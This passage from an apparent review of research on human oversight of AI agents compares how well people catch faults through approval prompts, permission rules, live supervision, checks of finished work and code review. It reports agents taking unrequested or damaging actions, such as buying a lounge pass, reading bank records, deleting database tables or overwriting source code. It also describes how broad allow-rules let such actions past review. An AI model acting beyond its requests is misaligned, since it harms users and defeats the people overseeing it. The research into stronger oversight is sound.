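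The limits made such a difference because 132 of the 143 out-of-scope actions broke a rule that appeared neither in the request nor in anything the agent had read, so the reviewer had no access to it. A stronger model didn't help either. When Yang and colleagues substituted Claude Opus 5.5, misses fell from 10 to 1, but only because the model refused to answer and Claude Code treats a refusal as a block. False alarms on a separate set of 224 authorised actions rose from 23 to 134.

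A person might do better, since the user who gave the instruction may know whose files they meant. But neither team showed the actions to people, so this is a guess. The user would also need to see who owned each file, and a prompt that displays only a delete command doesn't include that.

Even a command the user asked for can cause damage that its text does not show. *Shall We Approve?* (2026) describes two such cases that auto mode allowed. In one, the user told the agent to deploy a project by running a particular tool, which also overwrote the project's source code. In the other, a database update also deleted three tables. The paper proposes running the command in an isolated copy first and showing the reviewer what changed. A human reviewer would need the same evidence, because an approval prompt containing the tool's name does not show the damage.

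Stating the limits also prevented faults. When Yang and colleagues reran all the tasks with the added sentence, none of the three agents proposed an out-of-scope action in 384 runs. The researchers derived those sentences from the benchmark's answer key, so the limits were complete and correct, but an accounts clerk who tries to write down every limit on an invoice agent will leave some out.

### A personal assistant that does more than it should

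People without technical training also supervise agents, and their approvals concern purchases and private messages more often than shell commands. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) tested 113 people who didn't work in the software industry. They supervised a simulated assistant through one scripted day, in which it sorted an inbox, arranged a trip to the airport and wrote up travel notes. Eleven of its 18 actions served those tasks, and the other seven went beyond them, for example by buying a $25 lounge pass, reading bank transactions or posting publicly that the user was travelling.

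Yan compared three ways of giving permission:

- 34 people approved or denied every action. They blocked 59.6% of the seven unrequested actions.
- 44 people saw only the actions that a model had referred to them. They blocked 53.9%.
- 35 people first wrote rules for four kinds of action (spending, sending or publishing, deleting, and reading private information), choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each. This design blocked 39.6%.

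The people asked to approve every action also denied 5.9% of the actions their tasks required, which gives a d′ of about 1.8. They could tell requested from unrequested actions fairly well, but they still approved four in ten of the unrequested ones.

The screening model referred all seven unrequested actions to the person, along with three required ones, and allowed the other eight. People then approved 46% of the unrequested actions, so the 53.9% catch rate for model screening is a poor measure of the model's judgement. An organisation could still catch only about half of unrequested actions if its screening model refers every one to a person but can't block any itself.

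Most of the user-written rules also led to a prompt, because participants chose "ask" for 114 of the 140. For private information, 23 of 35 participants chose "ask", although "never" would have blocked two unrequested actions and no required ones. When prompted, participants approved 67% of the unrequested actions, compared with 40% among people who decided on every action. Of the 148 unrequested actions that went ahead under this design, participants had approved 133, and the other 15 ran automatically under an "allow" rule.

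Yan had registered the hypotheses and analysis in advance. The gap between user-written rules and approving everything remained statistically significant after a correction for multiple comparisons, but the gap between rules and model screening did not. Assignment to groups was not fully random, because Yan later added people to the rules group alone. Among the first 94 participants, whom the software had assigned at random, the rules group did even worse relative to the group that approved everything, blocking 25 percentage points less. The analysis of why the rules failed was exploratory, and it can't show why people who had chosen "ask" were so willing to say yes.

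Participants reported feeling in control under all three designs, and their ratings did not differ reliably between designs. A company that surveyed these users would not learn that one design let through 60% of unrequested actions while another let through 40%.

People sometimes welcome actions they did not request. Thirty of the 34 people who approved everything let the assistant call the airport to confirm a flight, which many travellers would appreciate. Excluding that call raises their catch rate to 68%. But some approvals contradicted what people had said they wanted. In the rules group, participants approved 24 of the 56 prompts for kinds of unrequested action they had ruled out in a questionnaire before the task.

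### Why the catch rates differ so much

Anthropic's testers caught 13.6% of faults, and Yan's participants caught 59.6% when every action needed their approval. The two experiments differed in at least six ways that could affect these rates, and no experiment has varied all of them on the same prompts.

| Difference | Anthropic's testers | Yan's participants | Evidence that it matters |
|---|---|---|---|
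| Prevalence | One planted fault per session | 7 of 18 actions | Tested in visual search, but not on approval prompts |
| Session length | Sometimes more than 50 prompts | 18 prompts | Measured by Anthropic, with a modest effect |
| Wording | Commands | Plain sentences | Conjecture, though one experiment varied the information shown |
| Kind of fault | Clearly dangerous | Unrequested, often minor | Catch rates varied by action in Yan's study |
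| Main job | A coding task | Supervising the assistant | Tested in a flight simulator, but not on approval prompts |
| Preparation | No hint about approvals | Questions about similar actions beforehand | Conjecture |

Session length can explain only a little of the gap. Even early in a session, Anthropic's testers caught 17%, more than 40 percentage points below Yan's figure. The modelling paper *Oversight Has a Capacity* argues that when reviewers tire, asking them about every action can be less safe than asking about fewer. Yan found no such benefit from cutting the prompts from 18 to 10, possibly because 18 prompts are too few to tire anyone.

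There is better experimental evidence that the content of the prompt matters. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) had 80 unpaid volunteers make 960 approval decisions, half of them about unsafe actions. In one example, a user tells an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send the auditor only the summary totals. The agent copies the raw invoice rows into a file and asks to send it to the auditor. The recipient is correct and the file name looks ordinary, so a person can spot the problem only if they know both the original restriction and where the file came from.

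Each volunteer used one of four versions of the prompt.

| What the prompt showed | Catch rate | False-alarm rate | d′ | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 45% | 8% | 1.3 | 16 seconds |
| The exact details of the action as well | 57% | 10% | 1.4 | 23 seconds |
| The details, the user's restrictions and a log of earlier steps | 68% | 13% | 1.6 | 39 seconds |
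| The same facts, arranged to show the action's overall effect | 76% | 14% | 1.8 | 33 seconds |

Approvals of unsafe actions fell from 55.0% with the short description to 24.2% with the best version, while approvals of legitimate actions fell only from 91.7% to 85.8%. People became somewhat more inclined to refuse, but the rise in d′ suggests that they also got better at distinguishing unsafe actions from legitimate ones. Most of the gain came from adding information. The further gain from rearranging it could be chance, since each version had only 20 users. The best version takes 17 seconds longer to read than the short one, which adds up to nearly half an hour a day for someone with 100 prompts.

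This experiment shows that information matters, but not whether plain language does. Wang, Li and Tian (2026) note in their review of how agents ask for permission, *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem*, that technical users can judge the raw text of a command but other people typically can't. Anthropic's testers were doing a coding study and presumably had some technical knowledge. Nobody has yet tested the same people on the same faults in both raw commands and plain language, and Yan lists that as future work.

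Information can't be the whole explanation either. With the barest prompt, Hossain and colleagues' volunteers still caught 45% of unsafe actions, more than three times the rate of Anthropic's testers. In their experiment, as in Yan's, faults were also frequent and reviewing was the participants' whole job. Both conditions improved detection in the older experiments on baggage screening and simulated flight, and they seem the most likely causes of the remaining gap. Hossain and colleagues warn that people may behave differently when violations are rare, and call for studies that vary how often they occur.

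Yan's data allow a rough comparison when faults are common. Unrequested actions made up 39% of the prompts for people who had to approve every action and 70% for people with model screening, yet the second group caught no more. If the prevalence of faults affects how well people catch them in approvals, it may do so mainly when faults are rare, as in Anthropic's sessions.

Anthropic's testers may have caught just 13.6% of the dangerous commands partly because faults were rare, which made them more reluctant to refuse. If that reluctance were the only difference between them and Yan's participants, whose d′ was 1.8, they would have refused only about one safe command in 500. Claude Code users refuse about one prompt in 33 in ordinary work, though perhaps often for reasons unrelated to danger. If the testers behaved at all similarly, they were also worse than Yan's participants at telling dangerous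 commands from safe ones, or weren't reading most of them. Anthropic could settle this by publishing how often the testers refused safe commands.

The kind of fault clearly affects how often people object. Among Yan's participants who were asked to approve every action, 79% blocked the public post about travelling but 12% blocked the call to the airport. This makes Anthropic's result more striking, because a clearly dangerous command ought to be easier to refuse than an unwanted lounge pass.

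Eight questions that Yan's participants answered before the task, about what an assistant should do on its own, may also have unintentionally helped them. Five described an assistant that, without being asked, bought an add-on, posted an update, deleted an old record, read financial accounts or read private messages. These cover six of the seven unrequested actions that followed, all except the call to the airport, which people allowed most often. That call was also the most harmless action, so the questions may have had no effect, but the catch rate of 60% could be too high for people who have had no such reminder.

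Anthropic's figure is the better guide for a programmer who approves commands while thinking about something else. Yan's is closer to what we might expect from someone who spends ten minutes only supervising an agent that often oversteps. Neither experiment tested an expert reviewing changes to a system they are responsible for, which is what most organisations have in mind when they promise human approval.

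### Watching an agent on manipulative websites

People can also watch an agent work and interrupt when something looks wrong. In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2025) studied this with 22 people and 16 mock websites. Each site contained a different "dark pattern", a design that manipulates visitors, such as a pre-ticked box that shares their data or a false claim that stock is running out. Every participant did eight tasks alone and supervised OpenAI's web agent Operator on the other eight. Participants didn't know the study was about manipulation.

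Participants avoided 10 of the 16 manipulative patterns more often when supervising an agent than when working alone, four equally often, and two less often. The paper's text counts 14 improvements, apparently including the ties. Avoidance rose from 33% to 80% for pre-ticked boxes and similar defaults, but fell from 40% to 25% for sites that misled visitors into registering an account. Only about 11 people faced each pattern in each condition, so one or two people could account for many of the smaller differences.

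Much of the improvement probably came from the agent. When Tang and colleagues ran Operator without a supervisor, it avoided 11 of the patterns and stopped to ask for confirmation on the other five, so a supervisor who did nothing would have avoided most of the manipulation. A person's judgement mattered more on those five. Avoidance there averaged 54% when people supervised Operator and 33% when they worked alone.

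Supervisors often avoided a trap without recognising it. Many stopped the task as soon as the agent did something unexpected, such as skipping the terms and conditions. This is a sensible precaution, but it would also stop some harmless tasks. The study could not count these false alarms because every site it used contained manipulation.

Participants reported noticing nothing manipulative in 66% of the tasks they supervised, slightly more than the 59% of those they did alone. The difference could be chance in a group this small, but the interviews suggest a reason. Several people had looked only at the product the agent picked. "I did not even see other ones," one of them said. Others struggled to follow a screen that showed the agent's written plan beside its actions, and 13 of the 22 said they had to guess why it had made a choice. Lower awareness isn't necessarily a failure of attention,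 because an agent that avoids a misleading offer also gives its supervisor less to notice.

Tang and colleagues showed participants recordings of an agent to avoid long waits and differences between runs. Participants could pause the video, approve by letting it play, or object by skipping the task. They couldn't take over the browser or correct the agent, and no real money or personal data was at stake. A live agent would let them intervene in more ways, but they would also have to sit through the waits, and attention tends to fade when nothing happens for a long time.

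## Experiments in which people check an agent's finished work

In four experiments from 2026, people who checked an agent's finished work identified only 44% to 54% of the faults, even though someone checking finished work usually has more time and evidence than someone answering prompts or watching a live run.

### Silent defects in an agent's code

*Looks Fine to Me* gives the most detailed account of how such checks fail. Its 36 participants, mostly intermediate Python programmers, each used a coding agent to complete six short tasks, such as merging overlapping classes in a timetable. The agent wrote its code directly into the file. The code was correct in two tasks, contained a silent defect in two, and visibly failed in two.

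Participants had to get the code through a set of automatic checks before handing it over. Code with a silent defect passed these checks. When code visibly failed them, a comment explained what was wrong. The researchers had told everyone that the checks covered only basic functionality and that a pass didn't guarantee the code met every requirement. Participants could also read and edit the code, run it on their own examples, or question the agent.

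The researchers looked at oversight in three ways. Perceived oversight is how well people think they have checked. Participants rated their confidence and thoroughness from 1 to 5 after each task. Behavioural oversight is what people visibly do to check, such as rereading the requirements, inspecting the code or running extra tests. Effective oversight is whether they resolve the defect. In ordinary work, an employer can usually measure only perceived and behavioural oversight, because it doesn't know which code is faulty.

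### Where the checks went wrong

The experiment produced 71 usable cases of a silent defect. The researchers traced how far each participant got towards fixing it.

| Stage | Cases that reached it | What stopped the others |
|---|---|---|
| Received code with a silent defect | 71 | |
| Made a check beyond the required one | 65 | 6 relied on the required checks |
| Examined a risk relevant to the task | 40 | 23 made only generic checks |
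| Produced evidence that could reveal the defect | 35 | 5 examined a different risk |
| Recognised the defect | 30 | 5 did not see what the evidence meant |
| Resolved the defect | 26 | 4 did not manage to fix it |

Participants resolved two more defects another way, at least one of them by reading and editing the code directly, which brings the total to 28, or 39%. Including the four defects that participants recognised but failed to fix raises the catch rate to 45%.

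Participants made some extra check in 92% of cases, so laziness explains few of the failures. More failures came from choosing what to check than from any other step. In 23 cases, participants made a generic check, such as rerunning the example supplied with the task or asking the agent to "check" its own solution. Participants resolved the defect in 26 of the 40 cases where they examined a relevant risk, and in two of the other 31.

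The billing task shows how a sensible test can miss a fault. The agent had to add up what each gym member owed from a list of approved charges, refunds and cancellations, but its code ignored refunds. If a member pays €50 and is fully refunded, the total should be zero, but the code gives €50. A careful participant might test a cancelled charge, since the requirements mention cancellations. The code handles those correctly, so the test passes, and only a test that includes a refund exposes the fault.

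Billing was nevertheless the easiest of the six tasks, and 9 of 12 participants resolved its defect. Only 1 of 12 resolved the defect in the timetable task, where the code merged classes that ran back to back. To find it, a participant had to think of testing a class that ends exactly when another begins. Because success rates varied so much between tasks, the overall figure of 39% depends heavily on which defects the researchers chose.

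Some participants left the checking to the agent as well as the coding. One asked it to handle edge cases, and another ran tests that the agent had written. A third relied on test cases and the required checks, and said, "When both passed, I assumed the solution was correct." Tests written by the agent can be useful, but if it has misunderstood what a refund is, its tests may contain the same mistake.

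Skill in Python seemed to help. Beginners resolved 17% of the silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced ones 57%, although there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference, which suggests that people don't get better at checking agents' work just by delegating to them often.

The stage-by-stage figures depend partly on judgement, because a researcher had to decide whether each check was relevant. When a second researcher independently coded a sample of participants' messages, the two agreed on 75% of them. The paper doesn't report how often people "corrected" code that was already right, so we can't calculate a false-alarm rate or d′.

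### Feedback and visible failures

After the first three tasks, participants saw how their solutions had done. They resolved 18 of 35 silent defects (51.4%) in the second round, compared with 10 of 36 (27.8%) in the first. They were no more likely to make an extra check, but the share of checks that examined a relevant risk rose from 50% to 63%. They also recognised the defect more often when they had revealing evidence, in 19 of 20 cases compared with 11 of 15.

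Feedback probably contributed, as it did in the older experiments on vigilance and visual search. One participant, surprised to have failed a task, concluded that "there might be a trap in the questions" and checked more thoroughly. But everybody received feedback, so the experiment can't separate its effect from that of practice with the interface. At work, feedback on defects that cause no obvious error may come months later or never.

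A visible failure may also make people more careful, though perhaps not for long. Participants resolved 12 of 24 silent defects that came immediately after a visibly failed task, but 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. The difference was barely statistically significant (p = 0.046), and it remained after adjusting for task difficulty.

This is suggestive at most, because the 11 cases came from only six people. The silent defect was also always their last task of the round, so they may have been tired. The counts also don't match. The paper reports that participants resolved 40% of all silent defects that followed a visible failure, which would be 14 of 35, but the two groups total 13. If the missing success belongs to the smaller group, its result was 2 of 11. Across all task orders, people did about equally well before a visible failure (39%) and after one (40%).

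### Interfaces for inspecting an agent's steps

If people often don't know what to check, a better display of the agent's work might show them. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) tested this idea in three successive studies, each with 12 employees of a large technology firm. The studies used Magentic-UI, a Microsoft Research agent that browses the web and shows its plan, a description of each action, and screenshots.

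In the first study, participants ran several tasks at once with the ordinary display. One task was to work out how much a family would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. Ten of 12 attempts gave a wrong answer. In six, the agent couldn't find the youth price and estimated it. Three participants noticed, but none got to the right answer. Participants complained that the log of steps was long and repetitive, and one said it was hard to go back to after missing something.

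The researchers then tried three ways of summarising the log. Participants recognised 39% of wrong answers with a flowchart of the agent's steps, 52% with a short text linked to screenshots, and 65% with a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Each summary came with different tasks, which may account for some of the gap. Participants' comments also help explain the flowchart's poor result, as people who accepted a wrong answer often said that the agent's process looked reasonable. A flowchart can show a sensible plan without revealing that the agent carried out a step badly.

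For the final study, the researchers built an interface around the list of requirements and assumptions. It marked each requirement as met, unknown or contradicted, and linked each one to the relevant part of the log and the screenshots. Twelve new participants each judged eight answers, four in the new interface and four with the ordinary log. Half of the eight answers were wrong.

| | Ordinary log | New interface |
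|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements | 35 of 48 (73%) | 37 of 48 (77%) |
| Wrong answers caught | 13 of 24 | 13 of 24 |
| Right answers rejected | 2 of 24 | 0 of 24 |
| Average time to catch a wrong answer | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Average confidence when accepting a wrong answer, out of 7 | 3.6 | 4.8 |

Counts calculated from the paper's percentages and averages show that the small gain in accuracy came entirely from two fewer false alarms. People caught exactly as many wrong answers as before. They caught them about 40 seconds faster, and when they missed one, they were more confident that they were right. With so few participants, the differences in accuracy and speed could easily be due to chance, and the rise in confidence is only just statistically significant.

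Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suspect that the green ticks beside requirements encouraged false confidence. The researchers had added the ticks by hand, following the agent's log, so a requirement that the agent wrongly logged as met still got a tick. Reviewers who relied on the ticks were therefore relying on the agent's own account. The test may also have understated the benefit of the interface, because participants could open a browser and do the task themselves. Many did, though several said they wouldn't go to that trouble in everyday life.

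Developers of two other interfaces report larger gains, but on an easier task. In *From Watching to Steering* (Yan, Lei and colleagues, 2026), 20 people answered multiple-choice questions about recordings of a coding agent's work. With VibeTrace, which draws the agent's steps as a branching diagram, they got 95% right and took 44 seconds on average. With the ordinary text log, they got 76% right and took 100 seconds. In *AgentGUI* (Zhao, Sohn and colleagues, 2026), eight people answered 93% of questions correctly with the new display, taking 90 seconds per question, and 80% with the old one, taking 145 seconds.

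Someone who is asked "why did this step fail?" already knows that something failed and roughly where to look. These interfaces seem to help people find evidence once they know what they are looking for. In *Looks Fine to Me*, most of the failures happened before people knew what to look for, so faster lookup might have prevented few of them. In a further study, Yan and colleagues asked eight experienced users of coding agents to judge for themselves whether errors had arisen. The study reported how usable the participants found VibeTrace, but not how many errors they caught.

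Software can also suggest what to check. In *DiscoveryAgent*, Queen, Ciucă and colleagues (2026) gave eight researchers an agent-written scientific paper with 36 planted errors. Four of the researchers had an "audit agent" that could search the full record of the work and rerun analyses. They reported planted errors at nine times the rate of the other four, who had only the paper and its code. Four people per group is too few for a reliable estimate, and the same team built both the audit agent and the system it audited. How much the people added is also unclear, because in a separate test an audit agent working alone found nearly all the planted errors, with few false alarms.

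### Judging the tests that a model writes

Reviewers who can't read all of an agent's code might read something shorter, such as an assertion, which is a line of code that raises an error if a program's result doesn't meet a given condition. For the billing task, an assertion might check that a charge and an equal refund add up to zero. But the reviewer still has to judge whether the assertion is right.

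In *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, Kaufman, Murali and colleagues (2026) tested 86 Python programmers, two-thirds of them professionals. Each saw ten short functions, which they could assume were correct, and an assertion about each function that a language model had written. Half of the assertions were wrong. The programmers accepted 74% of the correct assertions and rejected 49% of the wrong ones. Only 10% spotted the fault they missed most often, which was in an assertion that gave the wrong result when a list contained the same number twice.

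Plain-English comments didn't significantly improve people's judgements over no comment at all, even when they described the assertion exactly. When the comments left out part of what the assertion required, people judged correctly 54% of the time, compared with 63% with no comment, although the researchers treat this comparison as anecdotal. The incomplete comments also raised average confidence from 3.99 to 4.25 out of 5. The models that wrote the assertions are now old, but a newer model's mistakes may be no easier to see.

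People outside programming do about as well. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts checked an AI system's ratings of teaching videos after the researchers had replaced some of the ratings with wrong ones. The experts objected to 44% of the planted errors and to 10% of the correct ratings. They noticed 29% of the errors that were two points off and only 55% of those that were four points off.

| Work that people checked | Catch rate | False-alarm rate | d′ |
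|---|---|---|---|
| Code with silent defects (*Looks Fine to Me*) | 45% | Not reported | |
| A web agent's answers, ordinary log (Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues) | 54% | 8% | 1.5 |
| Model-written assertions (Kaufman and colleagues) | 49% | 26% | 0.6 |
| AI ratings of teaching videos (*EduPanel*) | 44% | 10% | 1.1 |

The catch rates are similar, but the programmers in the experiment by Kaufman and colleagues also rejected a quarter of the sound assertions. They were therefore much worse at telling good work from bad than the people who checked a web agent's answers.

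All four catch rates are well above the 14% of testers who refused a dangerous command in Anthropic's experiment. They are probably higher because checking was a main part of the job and faults were common. Half of the assertions, half of the web agent's answers, and half of the code that first passed the automatic checks in *Looks Fine to Me* were wrong.

### Confidence, time and activity

When an organisation doesn't know where the faults are, a reviewer's confidence is a poor sign that the review was good. Participants in *Looks Fine to Me* failed to resolve 43 silent defects, and in 34 of those cases (79%) they rated their confidence 4 or 5 out of 5. Average confidence in the first round was 4.30 when they had resolved the defect and 4.12 when they hadn't. They were almost as confident in the second round, even though they had just seen which of their solutions had failed. The programmers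 who judged assertions for Kaufman and colleagues were also about equally confident whether they were right or wrong, with averages close to 4 out of 5 in every case.

Ratings of thoroughness were more useful, but only for comparing a person with themselves. Sixteen participants in *Looks Fine to Me* resolved one silent defect and missed the other. On average, they rated themselves almost a point more thorough on the one they resolved. But people who tended to rate themselves highly did not generally check more. The ratings may also partly reflect success, since someone who has found and fixed a bug has good reason to feel thorough.

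Time spent was a stronger sign. Participants took 10.8 minutes on average when they resolved a silent defect and 5.8 minutes when they didn't, though some of the extra five minutes must have gone on the repair itself. The programmers who judged assertions had nothing to repair, and the gap was smaller. They took 123 seconds to reject a wrong assertion and 97 seconds to accept one.

More time on a task doesn't always mean a better check, because some tasks take longer. Participants spent an average of 8.7 minutes on the timetable task, where only one of them resolved the defect, and 6.1 minutes on the billing task, where nine did.

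What participants checked separated success from failure most clearly. They resolved 26 of the 35 cases in which they produced evidence that could reveal the defect. Kaufman and colleagues found a similar pattern when they asked ten more programmers to think aloud. In 18 of the 29 cases where these programmers judged an assertion to be wrong, they had worked through an example that should make it fail, usually to confirm a suspicion. They were wrong in 7 of the 12 cases where they relied at least partly on intuition.

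*Looks Fine to Me* found that the share of time without typing was 62% for defects that people resolved and 43% for those they missed. Typing rate and cursor distance did not differ between the two groups. People may have been reading or thinking when they weren't typing, so software that treats an idle keyboard as a sign of inattention could penalise the better reviewers.

Participants also wore smart glasses that tracked their eyes and a watch that recorded heart rate and breathing. Across all cases, people's eyes settled on fewer points per minute when they resolved a defect than when they missed one. But the 16 people who resolved one defect and missed another showed the opposite pattern. The watch readings did not distinguish success from failure.

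## Usage records and first-hand accounts of supervising agents

Experiments test people on faults that researchers have chosen. Companies that sell agents can instead count what far more people do in ordinary work, such as how often they approve, refuse or interrupt an action. These counts do not show how many faults people missed, because nobody has checked the approved actions for faults. Surveys, interviews and fieldwork help explain the counts, but they cover fewer people and often rely on people's own accounts of their habits.

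### Experienced users approve more and interrupt more

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) compares new and experienced users of Claude Code. People with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent carry out every action without asking in about 20% of sessions. Among people with about 750 sessions, the share was more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions. A turn begins when the agent starts on a request and ends when it finishes, asks a question or is stopped by the user.

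One reading is that oversight weakens with experience. Someone who auto-approves commands cannot stop one before it runs, and interrupting is too late if the command has already deleted files. Experienced users also let 91% of turns run without interrupting.

Anthropic prefers another explanation, that people change how they supervise agents as they gain experience. New users can refuse an action when the agent asks for approval, so they rarely need to interrupt. Experienced users let the agent run and step in when something goes wrong, perhaps with a better instinct for when to do so.

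A rough calculation shows how large this change of method would have to be. Suppose that people interrupt at one rate in sessions where they approve each action and at another in auto-approved sessions, and that experience changes only the mix of the two. If both kinds of session contain equally many turns, the rates would have to be 1% and 21%:

0.8 × 1% + 0.2 × 21% = 5% for new users

0.6 × 1% + 0.4 × 21% = 9% for experienced users

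Anthropic could test this by publishing the interruption rate for each kind of session. A smaller gap would mean something else contributed to the rise, such as harder tasks or longer turns. Longer turns give people more time to interrupt, so the rate per turn can go up even if nobody is paying closer attention.

Users also interrupt agents for many reasons besides faults. Anthropic had Claude sort 500,000 interruptions by reason. In 32%, the user was supplying missing technical context or a correction. In 17%, the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. In 14%, the user had received enough help or wanted to take the next step themselves. If experienced users interrupt for the same reasons as everyone else, they stop the agent to correct it or give it missing context in about 3% of turns.

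A low rate of intervention isn't necessarily bad, because an agent that makes fewer mistakes needs less correction. Among Anthropic's staff, interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session between August and December 2025, while Claude Code's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled.

The new and experienced users may also be different kinds of people. The comparison covers only accounts opened after 19 September 2025, and Anthropic published it five months later, so anyone with 750 sessions had averaged about five a day. People who used the agent that much may have trusted it more from the beginning. Manual approval was also the default setting, so some of the rise may come from people discovering that they could change it.

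Anthropic also looked at agents that other companies had built on its models. It had Claude judge from the text around each action whether a person was involved. A person seemed to be involved in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks and 67% on highly complex ones. Both figures are upper limits, because Claude sometimes saw human involvement where there was none. Even when a person took part in the conversation, they may not have checked the action. If the pattern is right, people are least involved in the tasks where they would find it hardest to spot a mistake afterwards.

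### Why people refuse plans but not prompts

When Anthropic made an automated reviewer the default in Claude Code in August 2026, it reported that people had approved 97% of permission prompts under manual approval. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier figure of 93%, so the share that people refused had fallen from 7% to 3%.

Anthropic takes such a high approval rate as a sign that many people approve prompts without reading them. That is plausible, but a careful reviewer would also approve nearly everything if nearly everything were safe. The table shows three invented groups of users who each refuse 30 of 1,000 prompts.

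| Users | Faulty prompts | Faulty prompts refused | Sound prompts refused | Catch rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful, with few faults to find | 30 | 30 | 0 | 100% |
| Careless, with few faults to find | 30 | 4 | 26 | 13% |
| Overwhelmed by many faults | 200 | 30 | 0 | 15% |

All three groups have an approval rate of 97%, so telling them apart requires knowing whether the 970 approved actions included 0, 26 or 170 faulty ones. The approval rate does limit the share of faults that people could be catching. If 10% of prompts were faulty, for example, people who refused only 3% of prompts could catch at most 30% of the faults. The experiment with 1,053 testers avoided the problem of not knowing which actions were faulty by planting a command known to be dangerous.

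Many users had also turned off at least some permission requests. A quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that bypasses permission checks. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a standing rule that let the agent run certain commands without asking, and Anthropic says this share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks.

Most of these rules were very broad. About 5% of users allowed any command, and another 43% allowed programs such as Python, which can do almost anything a command can. Such rules reduce coverage. For example, with a Python rule in place, the agent can use a Python script to delete a folder without a prompt.

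Under these rules, prompts mostly reach people who haven't switched them off, and only for commands those people haven't already approved. These users may be more careful than average, and the commands less routine, yet the users still approve 97% of the prompts.

The same product's users reject 39% of the plans the agent submits for approval, so they evidently don't accept whatever it proposes. A plan describes what the agent intends to do, in ordinary language and before the work begins. Prompts cover individual commands and often appear while the user is busy with something else. One person may face dozens or hundreds of them in a day.

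Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) suggests a further reason for the contrast. The company had a model list the decisions in about 400,000 Claude Code sessions and attribute each one to the user or to Claude. Users made about 70% of the planning decisions, such as what to build and what would count as finished, but only 20% of the execution decisions, such as which files to change and which commands to run. Someone who has left the choice of commands to the agent may have no opinion about whether a particular command is right.

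An organisation with limited reviewing time would therefore probably get more considered answers by asking people about plans than by asking about every command. But 39% isn't a catch rate either, because people may reject a sound plan when they have changed their minds or prefer another approach, and rejecting it is easy before work has started. Approving a plan also doesn't catch mistakes in carrying it out, so an organisation that moved all of its human review to plans would need another safeguard against those.

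### Serious harm in flagged sessions

Anthropic came closest to counting real faults when it compared flagged sessions. It found serious unrequested harm in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those with automatic review. Harm counted as serious if the grading model scored it 7 or above out of 10, where 7 meant something like deleting rows from a live database. Manual approval did worse at every severity level Anthropic tested.

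Anthropic doesn't report what share of sessions in each mode its software flagged, which could change the conclusion. Suppose there were 10,000 sessions in each mode, and the software flagged 100 of the manual ones and 300 of the automatic ones. At the reported rates, about six manual sessions and seven automatic ones would contain serious harm. Automatic review would then have a much lower rate of serious harm among flagged sessions, but a slightly higher rate overall.

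Users also chose their own mode, and Anthropic advised them to review the agent's actions themselves when making high-stakes changes to live systems. If they followed this advice, more of the work in which an agent could delete live data was done in manual sessions. Those sessions would then have a higher rate of serious harm even if people and the automated reviewer were equally good at stopping it.

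Standing rules also complicate the comparison. In a manual session, a rule that allows Python lets Python commands run without review. Auto mode ignores such broad rules and sends the commands to the automated reviewer. Some of the harm in manual sessions may therefore have come from actions that no person saw, although that harm would still matter to a company choosing between the two modes.

The grading model had to rate how explicitly the user had asked for each harmful action, which is difficult when the user clicked "approve" on something the agent proposed. If the model sometimes counted that click as a request, it undercounted unrequested harm in manual sessions, and the true gap is wider. People could make a better comparison by reviewing a random sample of sessions from each mode, with privacy protections, especially if the sample included sessions the software had not flagged.

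### Code review at a firm that doubled its output

Software companies have a second chance to catch faults after the agent finishes its work. A developer submits a change to the code as a "pull request", which a colleague traditionally reviews before it joins the main program. Anthropic reports that business customers who use auto mode produce about 25% more pull requests than those who don't. Auto mode may not have caused the whole difference, but more pull requests mean more work for reviewers.

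*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) follows a mid-sized software firm through a much larger increase. In June 2025, the firm's chief technology officer told staff to use AI to double completed pull requests per engineer within a year. The researchers examined 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026. Monthly pull requests per active developer rose from 21 to 44, and the firm's total volume rose to 3.1 times its early-2025 level.

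The number of people reviewing code grew only 1.5 times, so each reviewer's load roughly doubled. The company handled the extra load mostly with software.

| Share of pull requests with | Before | By the end |
|---|---|---|
| At least one human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review that included a written comment | 39% | 21% |
| Human approval without a comment | about 50% | about 50% |
| An automated review | about 19% | about 84% |

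These percentages understate how much the reviewers did. Because the total volume tripled, they reviewed about 2.4 times as many pull requests as before. But the number that no person reviewed rose roughly ninefold, assuming the first column describes early 2025. The typical pull request also grew from 35 changed lines to 61.

The median reviewer kept commenting on about three pull requests a month while their silent approvals roughly doubled. A silent approval doesn't prove neglect, since the reviewer may have read the code carefully and found nothing wrong. But if reviewers had read the extra code as closely as before, we would expect them to comment on more pull requests, unless the code had improved.

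The code may have been no worse. The share of pull requests that undid an earlier change fell slightly, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. He and colleagues take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality. It is consistent with automated reviewers successfully replacing people, but also with defects accumulating unnoticed, since a company undoes a change only after someone notices a problem, and fewer people were looking. The measures also miss code that works today but will be hard to maintain.

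AI-written pull requests were just as likely to receive a human review as other changes of similar size by the same author in the same month. They also attracted about 9% more human comments and took about 20% longer from first review to completion. Volume therefore seems a better explanation for the decline in human review than any special trust in AI-written work.

The firm was unusually enthusiastic about AI and gave its developers unlimited use of the tools, so its experience may be extreme. But *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* suggests something similar using public data.

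The 2026 paper covers 224 organisations that develop AI software openly on the code-sharing site GitHub. People other than the author reviewed about 80% of pull requests that showed no sign of AI use. The rate for AI-written ones was typically about eight percentage points lower. For contributors classed as "fleet operators", who appear to run many agents at once, the rate was below 30%.

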